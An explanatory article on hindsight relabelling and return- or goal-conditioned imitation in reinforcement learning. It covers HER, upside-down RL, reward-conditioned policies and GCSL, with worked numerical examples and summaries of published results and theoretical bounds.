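# Hindsight relabelling and return-conditioned imitation: learning to reach a chosen outcome from suboptimal logs

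## What a log can teach: policies, outcomes and labels

Hindsight relabelling and return-conditioned imitation are closely related methods for training a decision-making program from a record of past behaviour, even when most of that behaviour was mediocre. Each recorded episode gets a label for what happened in it, such as where a robot ended up or the score a player collected. A model, usually a neural network, learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label. After training, the user gives the model the current situation and the result they want, and the model's prediction becomes the next action. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing sequences of actions that earn reward, but the training is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to make predictions from examples, as an image classifier does.

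Hindsight relabelling and return-conditioned imitation rest on the idea that experience that is poor for one task may be excellent for another (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021, *RvS*). A robot that misses the office and arrives in the kitchen has demonstrated a way to the kitchen. It is much less obvious that a model trained on such accidents will achieve a better result than the log usually contains. That depends on the environment, the log and the choice of label.

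### Four trips of a delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot in a small building carries one parcel on each trip. It starts at the street door or at the lift, and the trip ends when it hands the parcel over. The log holds four trips.

| Trip | Start | First action and reward | Second action and reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | door | walk to hall, −1 | deliver to kitchen, +2 | 1 |
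| 2 | lift | walk to hall, −1 | deliver to office, +10 | 9 |
| 3 | door | deliver to yard, +5 | none | 5 |
| 4 | door | walk to hall, −1 | deliver to kitchen, +2 | 1 |

The *state* is the robot's situation at a given step, the *action* is what it does there, and the *reward* is the number that follows. A *trajectory* is one whole trip, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and the *return-to-go* is the sum of those still to come. Trip 2 has a return of 9, but its return-to-go from the hall onwards is 10, because that sum leaves out the −1 for walking to the hall. A *goal* is a state that somebody wants the robot to reach, such as the office.

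A *policy* is a rule for acting. It assigns a probability, π(a | s), to each action a available in state s. The *behaviour policy*, written β, is whatever process chose the actions in the log, and it may well be a mixture of several programs or human operators. From these four trips, one would estimate that β goes from the door to the hall two times in three and delivers to the yard one time in three.

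A reinforcement learner ordinarily finds out what an action does by taking it, but in *offline* reinforcement learning it has only a fixed log. People accept this restriction mostly for practical reasons. Collecting a new dataset after every change of policy is prohibitively expensive in the real world, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the restriction means that the learner does not know the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state, and cannot test a guess about them. Suppose the hall also has a staircase. It may lead to a customer who pays 50, or to a broken robot, and the learner cannot work out which from the four rows above. A second difficulty is that a policy that acts differently from β also ends up in different states, about which the log may contain little useful data. *Offline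 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names this problem, called distributional shift, as the key challenge of the field.

### Cloning, filtering and backing up values

The simplest use of a log is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the logged action from the state and ignores the rewards. This is reasonable if an expert produced the log. Here it reproduces β, and a cloned robot starting from the door has an expected return of about 4.1. It gets 5 in the yard a third of the time. Otherwise it loses 1 reaching the hall, where two parcels in three go to the kitchen.

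*Filtered cloning* discards the worse trajectories and copies the rest. In several of their comparisons, Emmons and colleagues kept only the 10% of trajectories with the highest return. If we keep the better half of the robot's log, trips 2 and 3, the cloned policy goes from the door straight to the yard for a guaranteed return of 5. This improves on 4.1 and takes little extra work. But trips 1 and 4 began with a good move and went wrong only in the hall, and the filter discards the good move along with the bad one.

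*Dynamic programming* uses every step of every trip to estimate the value of each step. It needs a *value function*. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and then following that policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action. In the hall, the average logged return-to-go is (2 + 10 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, so delivering to the office has an advantage of about 5.3 and delivering to the kitchen has an advantage of about −2.7.

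Those figures describe the behaviour policy. To do better than β, one assumes that the robot will take the best action from the next state onwards instead of the usual one. An action is then worth its immediate reward r plus the value of the best action in the state s′ that it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

(The general version averages over next states when the environment is random, and usually multiplies the second term by a discount factor slightly below 1.) Working out the right-hand side once and storing the result is a *Bellman backup*. The log gives Q(hall, office) = 10 and Q(hall, kitchen) = 2, so for walking from the door to the hall the backup is

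Q(door, hall) = −1 + max(10, 2) = 9.

The yard is worth only 5, so the robot should walk to the hall and then deliver to the office. No trip from the door earned 9. The backup used the second half of trip 2 to value the first half of trips 1 and 4.

Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this kind, applies the same backup to one recorded step at a time and moves the stored estimate part of the way towards the result. Murphy's worked example is a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first episode the last cell gets a value of 1, in the second the middle cell gets 0.9, and in the third the first cell gets 0.81, so information about the reward moves back one cell per episode. The estimates converge to the optimal values, whatever policy collected the data, if they are stored in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably and the data keep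 covering every action in every state.

A fixed log rarely covers every action, so the maximum in the formula can select an action that the log never tried. A neural network used in place of the table will produce some number for the untried staircase. If that number happens to be 50, the backup makes Q(door, hall) equal to 49, and there will be no new trips to correct it. Much of offline reinforcement learning therefore consists of precautions, such as keeping the new policy close to β or lowering the estimates for actions that β would not take. Emmons and colleagues complain that value-based methods tend to need complex tricks and delicate tuning, which is a large part of the motivation for trying imitation instead.

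### Imitation with a label

*Outcome-conditioned imitation* keeps every trajectory, as dynamic programming does, and trains by plain prediction, as cloning does. The *outcome*, written ω, can be any property of a trajectory. Emmons and colleagues study two kinds, a later state in the trajectory and the average reward over the remaining steps. *Hindsight relabelling* attaches ω to the data by labelling each trajectory with the outcome it achieved, whether or not that outcome was intended.

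With goals as labels, trip 1 gives three training examples. At the door, walking to the hall was a correct action for reaching the hall and also for reaching the kitchen. In the hall, delivering to the kitchen was a correct action for reaching the kitchen. Labelled this way, the log's seven actions give ten examples. With return-to-go as the label, each action gives one example, and trip 3 becomes a demonstration of how to earn exactly 5 from the door.

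Training then searches for the policy that makes the logged actions most probable, given their states and labels:

maximise the sum, over the relabelled log, of log π(a | s, ω)

The program draws a trajectory at random, then a step in it, then an outcome from what followed that step, and adjusts the network so that the logged action becomes a little more probable for that state and outcome. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Training uses no value function and takes no maximum over actions. After training, the user supplies the chosen outcome ω.

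The user may supply an ω that never appears with the current state in the log. For example, no training example pairs the robot being at the door with the office as its outcome, or with a return of 9. A lookup table would have no entry for such a request, but a neural network will still output an action, extrapolated from whichever examples it treats as similar.

Papers use several names for this family of methods. Emmons and colleagues coined RvS, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses RCSL, which covers only methods whose labels are returns. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) uses OCBC, short for outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning. In GCSL, or goal-conditioned supervised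 learning, the labels are goal states. Upside-down reinforcement learning got its name because the reward, normally predicted, becomes an input. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) analyses the last two together.

### What the label does to logged behaviour

If the log is unlimited and the model can represent any distribution over actions, the objective for each pair of state and outcome is the average log-probability of the actions that occurred with that pair. Only the true frequencies of those actions maximise this average, so the trained policy equals P(a | s, ω), the share of each action among the logged visits to s that ended in ω.

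Bayes' rule turns this into something more informative. The probability that action a and outcome ω both occur, starting from s, factors in two ways:

P(ω | s) · P(a | s, ω) = β(a | s) · P(ω | s, a)

Dividing by P(ω | s) gives

π(a | s, ω) = β(a | s) · P(ω | s, a) / P(ω | s)

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this for returns, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities for continuous returns. The first factor is the behaviour policy's probability of taking the action in s. The fraction divides how often ω followed this action by how often it followed on average. An action that made ω twice as likely as usual gets twice its logged probability, one that made no difference keeps its logged probability, and one that never occurred in s stays at zero.

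P(ω | s, a) describes what happened when the behaviour policy carried on as usual after the action. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for outcomes sampled from the discounted future, this probability is a Q-value of the behaviour policy for a task that rewards achieving ω. It can differ greatly from the value under the best continuation. In the robot's building, walking from the door to the hall is worth about 3.7 if β then chooses the recipient and 9 if a sensible policy does, so the hall looks worse than the yard in the first case and better in the second.

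Even a single decision shows the limits of reweighting. Suppose β goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Going left succeeds in 10% of cases, going right in 80%. Out of 100 logged attempts, 80 go left and 8 of those succeed, while 20 go right and 16 of those succeed. The log's success rate is 24%. Now condition on success. Of the 24 successful attempts 16 went right, so the policy goes right two thirds of the time, and the formula agrees:

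π(right | success) = 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.24 = 2/3

The new success rate is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.8, or about 57%. This is more than double the old rate and requires no value function, but it is well below the 80% achieved by always going right. The log contains enough information to find the better action, since a table of average results per action would show that right is better. Conditioning on the label reweights the logged behaviour, which does not by itself find the best action. Asking for a better outcome cannot help either, because there is no outcome above success.

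Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that in a one-step problem, the relative improvement in the success rate from conditioning on success equals the variance of the success rates across the logged actions, divided by the square of their mean. Here the mean is 0.24 and the variance is 0.0784, so the ratio is 1.36 and the success rate rises by 136%, from 24% to 56.7%. Over several steps, the same ratio computed at a state is a lower bound on the relative improvement from that state onward. The ratio cannot be negative, so exact conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy, provided that success is also the ultimate goal. But the improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, the log uses two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes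 1% of the gap to the better action.

Failed attempts also contain information, but conditioning on success does not use their actions. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, describe the opposite policy, which imitates failures; in the left/right case it goes left about 95% of the time. For one-step problems, they prove that training which also pushes the policy away from failed actions matches or beats imitating successes alone, if the weight on successes and the required margin between successes and failures are both large enough. This guarantee does not extend to every multi-step problem, since they construct one in which the combined method does worse at every setting.

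How far the label gets depends heavily on what β was already doing. The arithmetic is easy to repeat with the same two actions and different logs:

| Right in the log | Log's success rate | Right after conditioning | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 88.9% | 72.2% |

The environment and the request are the same in all three rows. A learner that can make new attempts can also repeat the procedure. If the policy that succeeds 57% of the time gathered a new log, conditioning on success again would produce a policy that goes right 94% of the time and succeeds about 76% of the time. An offline learner can't do this because it can't make new attempts. For labels that are returns, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a single round can be enough, under conditions on the environment, the log and the requested return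 that are stricter than those dynamic programming needs. In the left/right problem, left stays in the policy because it succeeds 10% of the time. If it never succeeded, one round of conditioning on success would be enough to select right every time, even from the log in which right made up 1% of the attempts.

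## 1993–2018: relabelling failed attempts with the goals they reached

Hindsight relabelling started as an aid to value learning, and its use for imitation came later. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal changes over time, such as a delivery robot that receives a new order after each errand. Ordinary Q-learning estimates values for a single reward function, so a new destination means learning again from nothing. Kaelbling's alternative, DG-learning, keeps a table of distances. The entry DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best route. After each step, which leads from s to s′, the program makes the update

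DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This is a Bellman backup that counts steps instead of rewards, which is why it takes a minimum.

The step from s to s′ would have been the same whatever goal g the agent was pursuing. In a companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling remarks that the goal matters in this update "only for bookkeeping purposes". The program can therefore repeat the update for every goal after every step. Suppose the delivery robot walks from the door to the hall on its way to the kitchen. If the table already lists the office as one step from the hall, the program can now enter a distance of two steps from the door to the office, even though the office was not the robot's goal. Kaelbling reports that with this all-goals updating, DG-learning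 mastered changing goals with about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed.

The computation per step in all-goals updating grows with the number of states, and the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A building with 10,000 positions, each a possible goal, and four actions would need 400 million entries. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) say all-goals updating later declined because it needed so much computation. They use a neural network that outputs values for every goal in one pass. On a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, it ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabelling each step 512 times was 264 times slower still. However, the network did worse on some easy goals because it has to divide its capacity among all 512.

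### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, update for only a few goals per step and pick them from those the agent reached. They wanted a robot to learn from the simplest reward, −1 for every step on which the target is not reached and 0 when it is. An agent that never reaches the target gets −1 every time, so the rewards contain no information about which actions were better. Engineers usually design a more informative reward by hand, which takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task.

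Hindsight Experience Replay, or HER, needs an *off-policy* value learner, meaning one that can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning qualifies. The value network takes the goal as an extra input, so it estimates Q(s, a, g). Training then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a goal g and run an episode with the current policy, plus some random exploration.
2. Store each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) together with g in a *replay buffer*, a memory from which the learner draws its training examples.
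3. For each transition, choose one or more additional goals g′ that the agent has reached.
4. Recompute the reward as if g′ had been the goal all along, and store the transition again with g′ and the new reward.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer and apply the usual value update.

Step 4 requires a rule that gives the reward for any goal, and a function that takes a state and returns a goal achieved in it. The paper compares four strategies for step 3. *Final* uses the last state of the episode. *Future* uses k random states from later in the same episode, *episode* uses k random states from anywhere in it, and *random* uses k random states from all of training so far.

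The paper's first test is a bit-flipping puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, action i flips bit i, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting row into a random target. Here is a failed episode with three bits, a start of 000 and a target of 111:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 | flip bit 3 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
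| 101 | flip bit 1 | 001 | −1 | 0 |

Every action earns the same reward under the original goal. The *final* strategy relabels the episode with 001, so the last action earns 0. If reaching the goal ends the episode and rewards are not discounted, the backups give Q(101, flip 1, 001) = 0, then Q(100, flip 3, 001) = −1, then Q(000, flip 1, 001) = −2. The *future* strategy could also relabel the first action with the goal 100, which that action reached immediately.

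This episode is a poor demonstration of how to reach 001. Flipping bit 3 at the start would have reached it in one move, but a program that imitated the relabelled episode would learn to flip bit 1. The value learner records only that flipping bit 1 is worth −2. Once another episode flips bit 3 from 000, that action gets a value of 0 and the greedy policy switches to it. In HER, then, relabelling supplies the rewards, and the maximum in the Q-learning update still selects the actions. Data relabelled for imitation needs to be better. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) relabels expert demonstrations this way, assuming that the expert took roughly the fastest route between any two states along the path.

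Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but easily solved it up to 50 with relabelling. At 13 bits there are 8,192 states, and an episode can visit at most 14 of them. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵, so the agent cannot have practised more than a tiny fraction of the targets, and the network must have generalised from the goals it happened to reach. The 13-bit limit probably depends on the implementation. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) found in a separate comparison that a plain deep Q-network learned nothing even at 8 bits, while the relabelled version learned at 8 and 16.

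### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm kept its fingers locked and moved a box to a target on the table. In the sliding task, it hit a puck towards a target beyond its reach. In the pick-and-place task, it moved a box to a target in the air. Half of the pick-and-place training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not otherwise get training to work when the target was always in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The value learner was DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network proposes the action.

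Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress on sliding and none on the others. With HER and the *future* strategy, DDPG solved all three "almost perfectly", in the paper's words. Performance was best with k = 4 or k = 8, when 80–89% of the buffer was relabelled data. Larger values of k worsened performance, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the shrinking share of transitions that keep their original goal. The choice of strategy mattered most for sliding, which only *future* solved almost perfectly.

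HER also helped when only one target mattered, although training on many targets was faster even then. Replacing the −1/0 reward with one based on the distance to the target made DDPG fail on every task, with or without relabelling, possibly because such a reward penalises clumsy early pushes. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

The researchers then transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with 1 cm of random error added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. The sample is small, but it suggests that the failures came from imprecise camera estimates of the box's position. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released pushing, sliding and pick-and-place as public tasks, along with others for a simulated hand. It also listed open research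 problems, including how to remove a bias in HER.

### Goals reached by chance

The bias comes from choosing goals after seeing what happened. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that it is harmless in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every state, because the correct values are then a fixed point of HER's average update, as they are for ordinary Q-learning. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which helps to explain why HER worked so well on them.

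In their counterexample, Blier and Ollivier add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. The action is a poor way to reach any particular goal, but wherever the agent lands becomes the relabelled goal, so every use of the action goes into the buffer as a success. They prove that HER overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time.

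Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, give a more ordinary case, a grid in which the short route crosses a square that stops the robot 75% of the time. Q-learning took the longer, safe route and HER took the short one. We can estimate HER's error by assuming that the destination lies just past the dangerous square, that a robot that gets through stays at the destination, and that k = 8, so the learner keeps the original goal for one sample in nine. Out of 100 crossings, 25 succeed, and all 25 count as evidence about reaching the destination, because relabelling leaves their goal unchanged. The 75 stopped robots never reach the destination, so they count only when the learner keeps the original goal, which happens for about 8.3 of them. The crossing therefore appears to succeed 25 times out of 33.3, or 75% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

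In general, among the transitions that received the goal g by relabelling, the probability of the next state is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

This has the same form as the formula for imitation with a label, except that the label reweights the environment's response, which the agent cannot choose, instead of the logged actions. Policies that imitate actions given a high return have a related problem with luck. Kaelbling's all-goals updating avoids the bias because it updates every goal after every transition, including goals the transition put out of reach.

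With continuous goals, a relabelled goal almost never exactly matches the commanded one, so in principle the value estimated for the commanded goal can still be correct. In practice, a neural network blends its estimates for neighbouring goals, and Schramm and colleagues note that the bias may persist until the agent has gathered an unacceptably large amount of data.

Their correction, USHER, adds some goals drawn at random, without regard to what happened, and reweights the samples. Let p be the probability that HER would select g as a hindsight goal after action a in state s, and p′ the same probability once the next state is known. If a share α of the samples for g comes from random draws, each sample gets the weight

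W = p / (α·p + (1 − α)·p′)

For the dangerous square, p = 0.25, and p′ is 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it stops. With α = 0.1, the mixed samples contain 92.5% successes and 7.5% failures. The successes get a weight of 0.27 and the failures a weight of 10, which restores the true proportions of 25% and 75%. In a real task, the program has to learn p and p′, and weights as large as 10 make training noisy. Schramm and colleagues got their best results by keeping the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3, which made training more stable but introduced some bias.

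In a simulation of a mobile robot throwing a ball in occasional wind, USHER reached a 75% success rate and HER 55%. In a driving task, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER learned to wait. Both methods were also tested on a physical wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked. When the route was blocked, the robot reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER. When it was open, the robot always succeeded with both. The two methods performed about equally on deterministic arm tasks. USHER needs roughly 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its guarantee assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

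### What counts as reaching a goal

In the arm experiments, the researchers defined the goal as the object's position before training. Many recent offline benchmarks use the entire state as the goal instead, which removes the need to choose but can make the task unreasonably strict. If a logged trajectory ends with a cube in the right place, the relabelled goal also includes the angle and speed of every joint in the arm at that moment.

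Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, observe that a state that achieves one goal also achieves every less specific version of it. Their method pairs each relabelled state g with a *query* q, a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables count. The goal is the set of all states that match g on the marked variables, within a tolerance. In one of their tasks, the state has 28 variables, and a query for the cube's position marks three. During training, the program draws a logged transition, a reference state and a random query, replaces the unmarked goal variables with learned placeholders, and recomputes success using only the marked ones. The underlying learning algorithm does not change. After training, the user supplies both the desired values and the query.

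Vélez García and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a suite of offline goal-reaching tasks, with five learning algorithms. On five tasks that involve moving cubes and other objects, the average success rate across the algorithms rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with random queries. Training only on the variables the official task uses, which requires knowing them in advance, gave 60.6%. The choice of goal matters for imitation too. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, one of the five algorithms, learns no values, and its success rate on the simplest cube task rose from 21% to 65%. In two mazes where the state is little more than a position, the three kinds of goal gave nearly identical averages, between 47.2% and 47.6%, as one would expect if irrelevant variables were the problem.

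A single trained model could also switch between goals. It placed the cube in the air 99% of the time, against 65% for a model trained on full-state goals, and positioned and turned the gripper correctly 99% of the time, against 72%. But it matched the cube's position and rotation together only 29% of the time, against 52%. In a maze with a four-legged robot, it also did worse than full-state goals under two of the value-based algorithms, scoring 54% against 82% with one and 30% against 61% with the other. Vélez García and colleagues acknowledge that training on many queries at once may cause interference, and that a query cannot make up for behaviour that the log rarely contains.

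These queries also require a list of named variables, which a camera image does not provide. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with robots that follow written instructions, where no simple function can read the achieved goal from the final state. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to judge what a failed attempt accomplished. The model is limited to a constrained judgment rather than a free description.

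## 2019: imitation without a value function

Hindsight Experience Replay still relies on a value learner to choose actions. In 2019, several groups dropped the value learner and imitated the relabelled actions directly. They argued that even a poor trajectory is a good demonstration of how to reach the outcome it produced. For example, a trajectory in which a spacecraft lands beside the landing pad is a good demonstration of how to land at that spot.

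How true this is depends on what the label includes. The failed bit-flipping episode is a poor example of how to reach 001 quickly, but a perfect example of how to be there after exactly three moves. Adding the number of steps to the label therefore removes the objection if the environment is deterministic. If chance plays a part, a trajectory shows only that its actions can produce the outcome.

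### Commanding a return and a deadline

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training a network to follow commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

The network's inputs are the state s, a desired return d and a desired horizon h, which is the number of steps allowed. To make a training example, the program picks two moments in a logged trajectory. It takes the state and action at the first moment, adds up the rewards between the two, and counts the steps. The loss is −log π(a | s, d, h), so it falls as the network gives the logged action a higher probability. The delivery robot's log contains seven different commands:

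| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Logged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 5 | 1 | deliver to yard |
| door | 1 | 2 | walk to hall |
| door | −1 | 1 | walk to hall |
| lift | 9 | 2 | walk to hall |
| lift | −1 | 1 | walk to hall |
| hall | 2 | 1 | deliver to kitchen |
| hall | 10 | 1 | deliver to office |

Longer trajectories contain far more examples. Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million in a single trial of 1,000 steps. Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that run to the end of the episode, which would remove the two rows with a return of −1. This discards most of the examples, but the remaining ones match the aim of earning a high total by the end.

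The algorithm gathers its own log as it learns:

1. Run some episodes with random actions and store them in a replay buffer.
2. Train the network on the buffer, which keeps only the best episodes so far (600 of them in the spacecraft task).
3. Take the highest-return episodes in the buffer and compute the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns. Draw the next desired return at random between M and M + S, and set the desired horizon to the average length of those episodes.
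4. Run new episodes with these commands. After each step, subtract the reward received from the desired return and 1 from the horizon. Add the episodes to the buffer and go back to step 2.

If the best three episodes returned 180, 200 and 220, the program sets a target return between 200 and about 216. The network has seen few examples that good, so it has to extrapolate, and some of the new episodes will be better than the old ones partly by chance. Those episodes replace the worst ones in the buffer, which raises M and the next target. Schmidhuber had suggested higher targets, such as twice the highest reward so far. He also suggested an extra input meaning "more than", so that an episode with a return of 100 could also serve as an example of getting more than 50.

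The program can also improve without extrapolation. In the swimming task described below, the best setting that Srivastava and colleagues found used only the single best episode in step 3. One episode has no spread, so the target would have been only to match the best result so far. Improvement there probably came mostly from random variation in the actions, combined with a buffer that kept the episodes that happened to score well.

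### How upside-down reinforcement learning performed

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with established algorithms on four simulated tasks, running each algorithm 20 times per task. All the algorithms learned to land a spacecraft, defined as reaching an average return above 200. Upside-down reinforcement learning did about as well there as a deep Q-network, but it learned more slowly and finished lower than A2C, which trains a policy using a value network. It comfortably beat both the deep Q-network and A2C in a level of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs. At making a three-link robot swim, it beat TRPO and PPO, two methods that adjust a policy directly to raise its expected return, and matched DDPG, whose scores were erratic. Its worst task was balancing a double pendulum on a cart. The other algorithms typically solved this within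 a million steps, but some of the upside-down runs had not solved it after five million.

The researchers then withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The other algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, and only a carefully tuned A2C still landed the spacecraft well. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance and improved on the pendulum. Delaying the reward doesn't change an episode's total return, but a value learner has to propagate the late reward back through many steps.

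A trained network can also obtain a lower return when commanded to. For one spacecraft policy, the commanded and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98. But this control varied with the random seed. Of two policies trained identically with delayed rewards except for the seed, one obtained returns close to those commanded, while the other scored above 200 for most commands. A network can reduce its loss for a while without using the command, particularly early in training, when the episodes are much alike. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply appended the command to the state, and more reliable ones with networks in which the command multiplies the signals computed from the state.

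### Conditioning on a return or an advantage

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar algorithm at about the same time. Its network takes the state and a number Z, and the loss is −log π(a | s, Z). Z is the discounted return-to-go in one version, RCP-R, and the advantage in the other, RCP-A. The advantage is the return-to-go minus an estimate of the state's value. For the robot's delivery from the hall to the office, Z would be 10 in RCP-R and about 5.3 in RCP-A. A return of 10 may be easy in one state and impossible in another, whereas "5 better than usual" has a similar meaning everywhere. But RCP-A needs a value function to compute its labels, whereas RCP-R does not need one.

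In each round, the program draws a target from a distribution over Z, runs the policy with it, labels the new steps with the Z they achieved, and retrains. The buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, good or bad. After training, the program updates the distribution of targets.

Kumar and colleagues derive this update from a constrained problem. They look for the distribution over trajectories τ and returns Z that has the highest expected return, while staying within a fixed distance of the logged distribution p. The solution is

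p*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) · exp(Z / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger departure from the log. Splitting each side into the probability of the return and the probability of the trajectory given that return produces two rules:

p*(τ | Z) = p(τ | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p(Z) · exp(Z / β)

The first rule is plain imitation, since trajectories with the same return keep their relative probabilities. The second rule produces all of the improvement by shifting the requests towards higher returns. For instance, if logged returns follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and β is 20, the requests have a mean of 120. In the actual algorithm, the targets follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on a smoothed maximum of the values in the buffer. For evaluation, the target is one standard deviation above the mean.

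Going from these rules to a trained policy assumes that the environment's response is independent of Z. This is correct in a deterministic environment, but when chance affects the return, a high Z also selects trajectories in which the environment happened to respond well.

RCP-A did substantially better than RCP-R on all four benchmark tasks. It also beat TRPO and did at least as well as PPO, but it learned more slowly than soft actor-critic, a leading value-based method, and ended with lower returns. In the spacecraft task it reached an average return of 238. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning, although Srivastava and colleagues report more than 200 for that algorithm in a later version of their report.

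Srivastava and colleagues point out a possible reason for RCP-R's weakness. RCP-R labels each training step with the return still to come, but keeps the target fixed during a new episode. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, states near the end appear in training only with small labels, yet the policy still receives the original large target when it reaches them. Upside-down reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by subtracting rewards from the target as they arrive.

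Kumar and colleagues also weighted each training example in proportion to the exponential of its return or advantage, which substantially improved both versions. RCP-A then performed about as well as advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that uses such weights but gives the policy no label. Kumar and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the two training steps are nearly the same. The result also suggests that the label added little once the examples were weighted.

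### GCSL: commanding a future state

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL, uses neither returns nor advantages. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, give the policy the current state, a goal state and the number of steps remaining. If a trajectory was in state s_t and reached state s_(t+h) after h more steps, the logged action a_t becomes the correct answer for that goal and horizon:

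loss = −log π(a_t | s_t, s_(t+h), h)

A trajectory with 50 states contains 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is a training example. In each round, the program samples a goal, runs the policy towards it, adds the trajectory to the data whether or not it reached the goal, and retrains the policy on everything collected so far.

GCSL samples its goals from a fixed distribution, which in the experiments is uniform over reachable positions. It therefore has no counterpart to asking for slightly more reward. Many early goals are far beyond what the policy can do, but a near miss adds examples of getting close to the goal, which may help the next attempt. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this exploration is limited, since it relies mainly on randomness in the policy to discover anything new.

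### What the bound guarantees

Let J(π) be the probability that the policy π is at the commanded goal when the episode ends. Let J_GCSL(π) be the expected sum, over a logged trajectory, of the log-probabilities that π gives to its actions when the label is the final state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

where T is the length of an episode and C does not depend on π. The quantity α is the largest difference between the action probabilities of π and those of the policy that gathered the data. Better imitation thus raises a lower limit on the success probability, as long as the policy does not change much.

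That limit can be far too low to be useful. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, the middle term is 0.98, while J cannot exceed 1. Relabelling loosens the bound further when the policy misses most of its goals and its misses look very different from its hits, as is likely early in training. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) note in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that the bound raised hopes of convergence to the best policy in any environment, and they disprove this for a wide class of stochastic environments.

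A second theorem is much stronger. It requires a deterministic environment and data from a policy that gives every action some probability in every state. Suppose that π differs from the perfect solution to the imitation problem by at most ε at every state, goal and horizon. Then

J(π*) − J(π) < εT

where π* is the best possible policy. With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the success rate is less than 5 percentage points below the best achievable.

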